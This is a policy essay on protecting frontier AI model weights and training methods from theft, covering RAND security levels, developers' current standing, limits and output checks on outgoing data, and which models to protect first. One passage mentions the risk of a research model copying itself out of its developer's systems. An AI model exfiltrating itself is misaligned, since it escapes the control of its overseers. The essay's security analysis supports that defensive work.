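RAND's measures for SL3 include interfaces that let employees run a model without being able to copy it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models developers use internally, gives two examples of SL4 measures. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs approved in advance. The other is hardware that limits how much data can leave.

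The top security levels would change how a company works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a developer might need to protect its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind its models, from states. The measures include isolated buildings that block stray electronic signals, government-standard background checks, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Protecting weights should be less disruptive, since a file on a server is easier to contain than knowledge in people's heads. Even so, a developer may need government help to reach the highest levels.

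Nobody seems to have published what SL4 or SL5 would cost. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that lost speed is a bigger problem than the expense. He explains that if fewer employees can access the weights, some will find it harder to contribute, and if teams can't see each other's work, fewer people will examine each problem. A company that slowed its research by half, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, couldn't stay at the frontier for long.

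Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), she thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had already put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

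### Where the leading developers stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Rosen told the newspaper that neither company was fully at SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because outsiders can't easily check who must approve access to a file or which alarms go off when somebody copies it. RAND might have rated the company too low or too high.

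The objection matters much less for the finding about states, because Anthropic had already reached the same conclusion. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defined the company's protections as covering cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Excluding sophisticated insiders also fits a rating just below RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

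A single level leaves out some detail, though. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, lists ten protections for the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and hourly log-ins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic also uses allowlisting, an SL4 measure. Its limits on outgoing data come close to SL4, but as of February it enforced them in the network rather than in hardware. Anthropic blacked out the caveats to six of the ten protections, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work. OpenAI has published less about its protections.

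Small teams got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems this year. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. At Anthropic, contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic found that the contractors hadn't accessed any weights, and there is no public sign that Hacktron's researchers did either. The break-ins still suggest that neither company can assume it meets SL3.

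Both companies seem to know they have a problem. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic accepts that it has to improve its security quickly and dramatically. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI developers are also hiring from American intelligence agencies to help them resist foreign spies.

### Strongest against the thieves with the fewest chips

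Present defences are designed to stop criminals, who usually have few chips, and are weakest against states, which may have tens of thousands. If defences were matched to the value of a theft, these priorities would be nearly reversed. In the earlier example, the same stolen model was worth $23,500 to a group with one server and $82 million to a state with 28,000 chips. The group wouldn't spend anything close to $1 million, RAND's limit for a criminal syndicate, to steal the model. The state would make a large profit even if the theft cost $10 million, RAND's limit for a standard state operation, and neither company claims it can stop such an operation.

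SL4 could deter the state without making theft impossible. A state that can't succeed with a standard operation has to mount a top-priority one, for which RAND allows up to $1 billion. If the operation costs more than $82 million, the theft no longer pays. Even the top cyber powers can mount only a few such operations a year, so the state would have to choose the model over other things it badly wants.

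Developers still can't neglect criminals and other small actors. A group with one server can do a lot of damage if the job needs the model to do only a few tasks. A free model will usually do such a job nearly as well as a stolen one. That isn't true in the months after a sudden advance like Mythos Preview, and the cost of inference would hardly have hindered a gang that had stolen that model.

Small groups are also getting better at using such models. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that this approach had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including individuals working alone. Anyone can download software that provides much of the scaffolding, so a small group with stolen weights would have less work to do before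 it could use them.

SL3 has two further benefits that don't depend on how many chips the thief has. It makes it harder for an employee or activist to steal and publish the weights, which would let anyone with enough chips run the model, and harder for a state to get the weights by bribing an employee. So SL3 looks like a sensible minimum for any model clearly ahead of the freely available ones, and the most valuable models need SL4 as well.

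### Is it possible to keep a state out?

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it wouldn't be worth it. He takes their case seriously. A defender has to block every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and the United States and Israel sabotaged a heavily guarded Iranian nuclear site with Stuxnet, an attack that reportedly cost about $1 billion. An AI company depends on hardware and software from many suppliers and changes its systems constantly. It also can't just require everyone to have a security clearance, because many of its most important researchers are foreign citizens.

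He thinks developers should concentrate on protecting the weights of their most important models rather than try to protect everything. Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to defend than other secrets, because the file is large and hardly anyone needs to read it.

Brundage compares the weights to the private keys that secure websites depend on. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, but the organisations that hold them routinely keep them safe. They can do this because a computer can use a key on somebody's behalf without revealing it.

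The comparison with cryptographic keys is encouraging but inexact. A key is small enough to lock inside one purpose-built device, whereas a frontier model runs on thousands of chips, often in several companies' data centres, and its developer keeps replacing it. Anthropic expects this exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. However, a multi-terabyte model takes time to move, while a thief can copy a key almost instantly.

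Brundage also concedes that confidential computing, an important part of the technology, wasn't ready when he wrote. It protects data even while a chip is processing it, but it didn't scale to models as large as the ones companies sell. He wants governments and donors to fund research on it, along with free, well-documented software that lets any developer give its staff access to a model without exposing the weights. If companies share these costs, none of them has to solve the whole problem alone.

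In 2024 RAND advised developers to start working towards SL5 immediately, because their expected path would leave them far short of it. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team is similarly pessimistic about the path but optimistic that people can solve the problem. The main argument for starting early is that, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers can take years to arrange. They say a company that might need these later should plan them now. A developer that starts only when its model is worth a billion-dollar operation to steal could therefore go years without adequate protection.

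Ord argues that costly inference makes weights somewhat less valuable. His argument weakens this advice for models that a thief would want to run throughout an economy, but it hardly applies to a state that wants a few thousand copies for research. It is therefore a better reason to give SL5 to fewer models than to delay it.

### Who pays for the lost speed

The doomers' point about slower research is harder to answer than their point about feasibility. If SL4 slowed a developer's research by 10%, to pick a round number, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. In the earlier example, a state that stole a model six months ahead of its own got about 1.8 times as much from its experiments over the next six months, which is nearly five months of extra research. By this crude measure, SL4 would be worth the slowdown if it prevented one such theft every four years.

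But the developer would see it differently, because it would bear the whole slowdown and fall behind its American competitors, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Brundage notes that the company's reputation might not even suffer, since the public may never find out about the theft. So a developer can have good commercial reasons to refuse a measure that its government would want.

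A rule that applied to all American developers would remove most of this disadvantage. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urges governments to require developers, and the companies that host models for others, to secure the systems they control. Including the hosts makes sense after the Fireworks break-ins. Rosen adds that the government could share classified threat assessments and its own expertise, which no company can buy.

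A national rule wouldn't slow foreign competitors. That is a reason to apply the most disruptive measures to only a few models, and to begin with the measures that slow a company down least.

### Limits on what leaves the data centre

Limiting outgoing data is one of the less disruptive measures, because a model's weights are much larger than the text it writes in a conversation. The time a thief needs to copy a model over the network is at least the model's size divided by the amount of data that can leave each day. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain responds to the theft of its weights by closing many of its high-speed connections. The file for its next model is about 10 terabytes, and *AI 2027* estimates that stealing it would take over three months, which implies that less than about 110 gigabytes could leave each day.

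A company with many customers can't set the limit that low. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in one day, which is roughly 670 gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. The larger American services presumably produce much more.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose checking the text itself, in case an attacker who has taken control of a server hides pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted computer that knows the seed can work out which token an honest server should have chosen. Chips don't always produce identical results, so instead of requiring a perfect match, the check estimates how likely each token was under honest operation and flags the improbable ones. This leaves very little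 room for hidden data.

The trusted computer can check a whole answer at once, which is several times faster than generating it token by token. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the method left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity, with a false-positive rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, that would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. The same check can reveal ordinary software faults, which gives a company another reason to pay for it.

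The next table shows the results of this calculation for the 4-bit model sizes used earlier. It assumes the thief can use the whole daily allowance, so real thefts would probably take longer.

| Model | Size | At 1,000 GB a day | At 100 GB a day | At 1,000 GB a day with output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 0.14 TB | 3 hours | 1.4 days | 4 weeks |
| V4-Pro | 0.8 TB | 19 hours | 8 days | 160 days |
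| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 34 hours | 2 weeks | 280 days |
| Invented model | 8 TB | 8 days | 80 days | 4.4 years |

A theft that takes days or weeks gives the developer a chance to notice and intervene. One that takes months may deliver a model that is already out of date, because open-weight models tend to catch up in about four to seven months. With output checks, a thief would need more than five months to copy a model the size of V4-Pro before being able to run it.

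The January 2025 forum post on inference scaling warned that smaller models would be easier to get past upload limits. They would also be easier to get past output checks, because a smaller file takes proportionally less time to smuggle out. Even with these checks, a thief could take a model the size of V4-Flash in four weeks and keep most of the lead. If the smaller model has to reason for longer, the extra cost would matter little to a group that wants only 20 tasks done.

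The best models may stay large, since heavily trained models still do better at the hardest tasks. But a company that relies on upload limits has reason to consider a model's file size, as well as its capabilities, when deciding how to protect it.

Rinberg and colleagues tested their method only on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far fewer than V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion. The method needs a checking computer that the attacker doesn't control, and it covers only data hidden in the model's answers. Brundage's plan for a secure data centre therefore adds guards, cable inspections, and a rule that several people must watch anyone who goes near the chips. He would also hire well-funded teams to attack the system repeatedly to test whether it works.

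### Which models come first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should start with the models they use internally and protect the riskiest of them well enough to stop standard state operations. It recommends that each company list all its internal models and assess them automatically, because some variants never go through the tests that would trigger stronger protection.

Unreleased research models should come first. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company was using it heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, and had no plans to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that Model 2 was only about a month ahead on a general index of ability. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's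 researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A state that wanted to speed up its own AI research would care much more about the second result.

A model like this is also easier to isolate than a commercial one because it has no customers. RAND notes that customers need constant online access, which restricts how far a company can cut a model off from the internet. If 1,000 researchers each took 10 megabytes of text out of the data centre every day, which is more than anyone could read, the total would be 10 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing an 8-terabyte model would take more than two years, even if nobody checked the outputs.

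A research model needs access to the company's code and chips, so restricting that access would slow the research it is meant to speed up. But the same restrictions also help against a model that tries to copy itself out. Anthropic gives that risk as one reason for securing its weights, and Zvi isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

Developers keep some versions of their models without safeguards. They use some that never refuse requests in safety tests, and they deliberately train others to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A skilled thief gains little from a version that merely lacks refusals, because refusals are easy to remove from the ordinary model. Someone who knows nothing about machine learning would gain more, since that version is ready to use.

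Extra training in a dangerous skill adds more to the value of a stolen model than weaker refusals do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber, which is meant for approved defenders, to be better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.4, so a thief would get an ability that the ordinary model doesn't have. GPT-5.5 Cyber is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, so a thief would gain less by stealing it instead of the ordinary model.

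A public model with safeguards and a restricted model without them can have the same weights. Anthropic, for example, sold Fable 5 to the public and restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations, but the two have identical weights. Fable 5 has additional classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, so the public product's weights need as much protection as the restricted product's.

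Released closed models can be secured last if open models nearly match them. RAND excludes published models from its advice because there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. Guarding a closed model likewise matters less as open models catch up. The comparison should cover long operations as well as short tests, since the closed models' advantage is often in long operations.

On this evidence, a reasonable order would be:

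| What to protect | Who gains most from stealing it | Level to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased research models | States with large fleets | SL4 soon, with work towards SL5 starting now |
| Models with a sudden advance in hacking or biology, including specially trained versions | States and small groups | SL4 until free models catch up |
| Other versions without safeguards | Groups with little technical skill | At least the level of the ordinary version |
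| Released models with a modest lead | States that want to run them on a large scale | SL3 |
| Models that free ones match on long tasks as well as short ones | Almost nobody | Ordinary security |

Most models would move down this table within a year. A model that its developer uses internally for three months before release would need the strongest protection for about seven to ten months in all. The developer would have only a few models at that level at any time, which keeps the cost down.

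### Guarding the methods as well

For some thieves, a developer's algorithmic insights may be worth more than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. A country that stole a year's worth of insights could therefore benefit about as much in training as it would from tripling its chips, but a criminal group with one server would gain almost nothing.

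Insights are much harder to contain. An employee can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of stealing them, and the experts they consulted rated approaches that work through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Their main remedy is to divide up the information so that fewer people know all of it.

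The five proposed security levels for insights match the attacker classes, and protecting insights at any of them also requires suitable protection for the weights. The lowest two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules about who may see what, programmes to detect disloyal employees, separated networks and checks on suppliers. A normal company could probably manage it. The top two would restrict researchers' daily work even more than the equivalent protection for weights.

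Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their algorithmic secrets. He would concentrate on protecting the weights, because he argues that insights are valuable only to those with the chips to use them. His argument holds for most thieves but is less convincing for China, which has many chips and good laboratories. China's own models nearly match many released American ones, so a better training method could be worth more to it than the weights of one of those models.

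A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. For a company whose main worry is China, the third level seems a better target for insights, since it doesn't require the most disruptive measures. Going beyond that probably makes sense only for a few methods, such as those behind an unreleased research model. That model's weights would still need protection first, because they can reveal some of those methods.

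### What chip controls can add

Export controls on chips compete with security for political attention more than for money. Developers pay for their own security, while the cost of the controls falls mainly on the government that enforces them and the chipmakers that lose sales. Unlike security, the controls still work after a theft, but mainly against thieves who want to use the model on a very large scale.

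Stolen training methods can undermine chip controls, because they let a country train better models with the chips it already has. If the United States halved China's chip supply but lost a year's worth of training methods to it, China would still have about one and a half times the effective training compute it would have had without the controls or the theft. So a government that relies on chip controls should also care how well its developers keep their methods secret.

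Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder. Someone who can no longer get enough out of a model through an account has more reason to steal the weights. Developers should still add these protections, but they should also protect the weights better at the same time. Otherwise, a state that now sends millions of questions to Claude might spend the money on a break-in instead.
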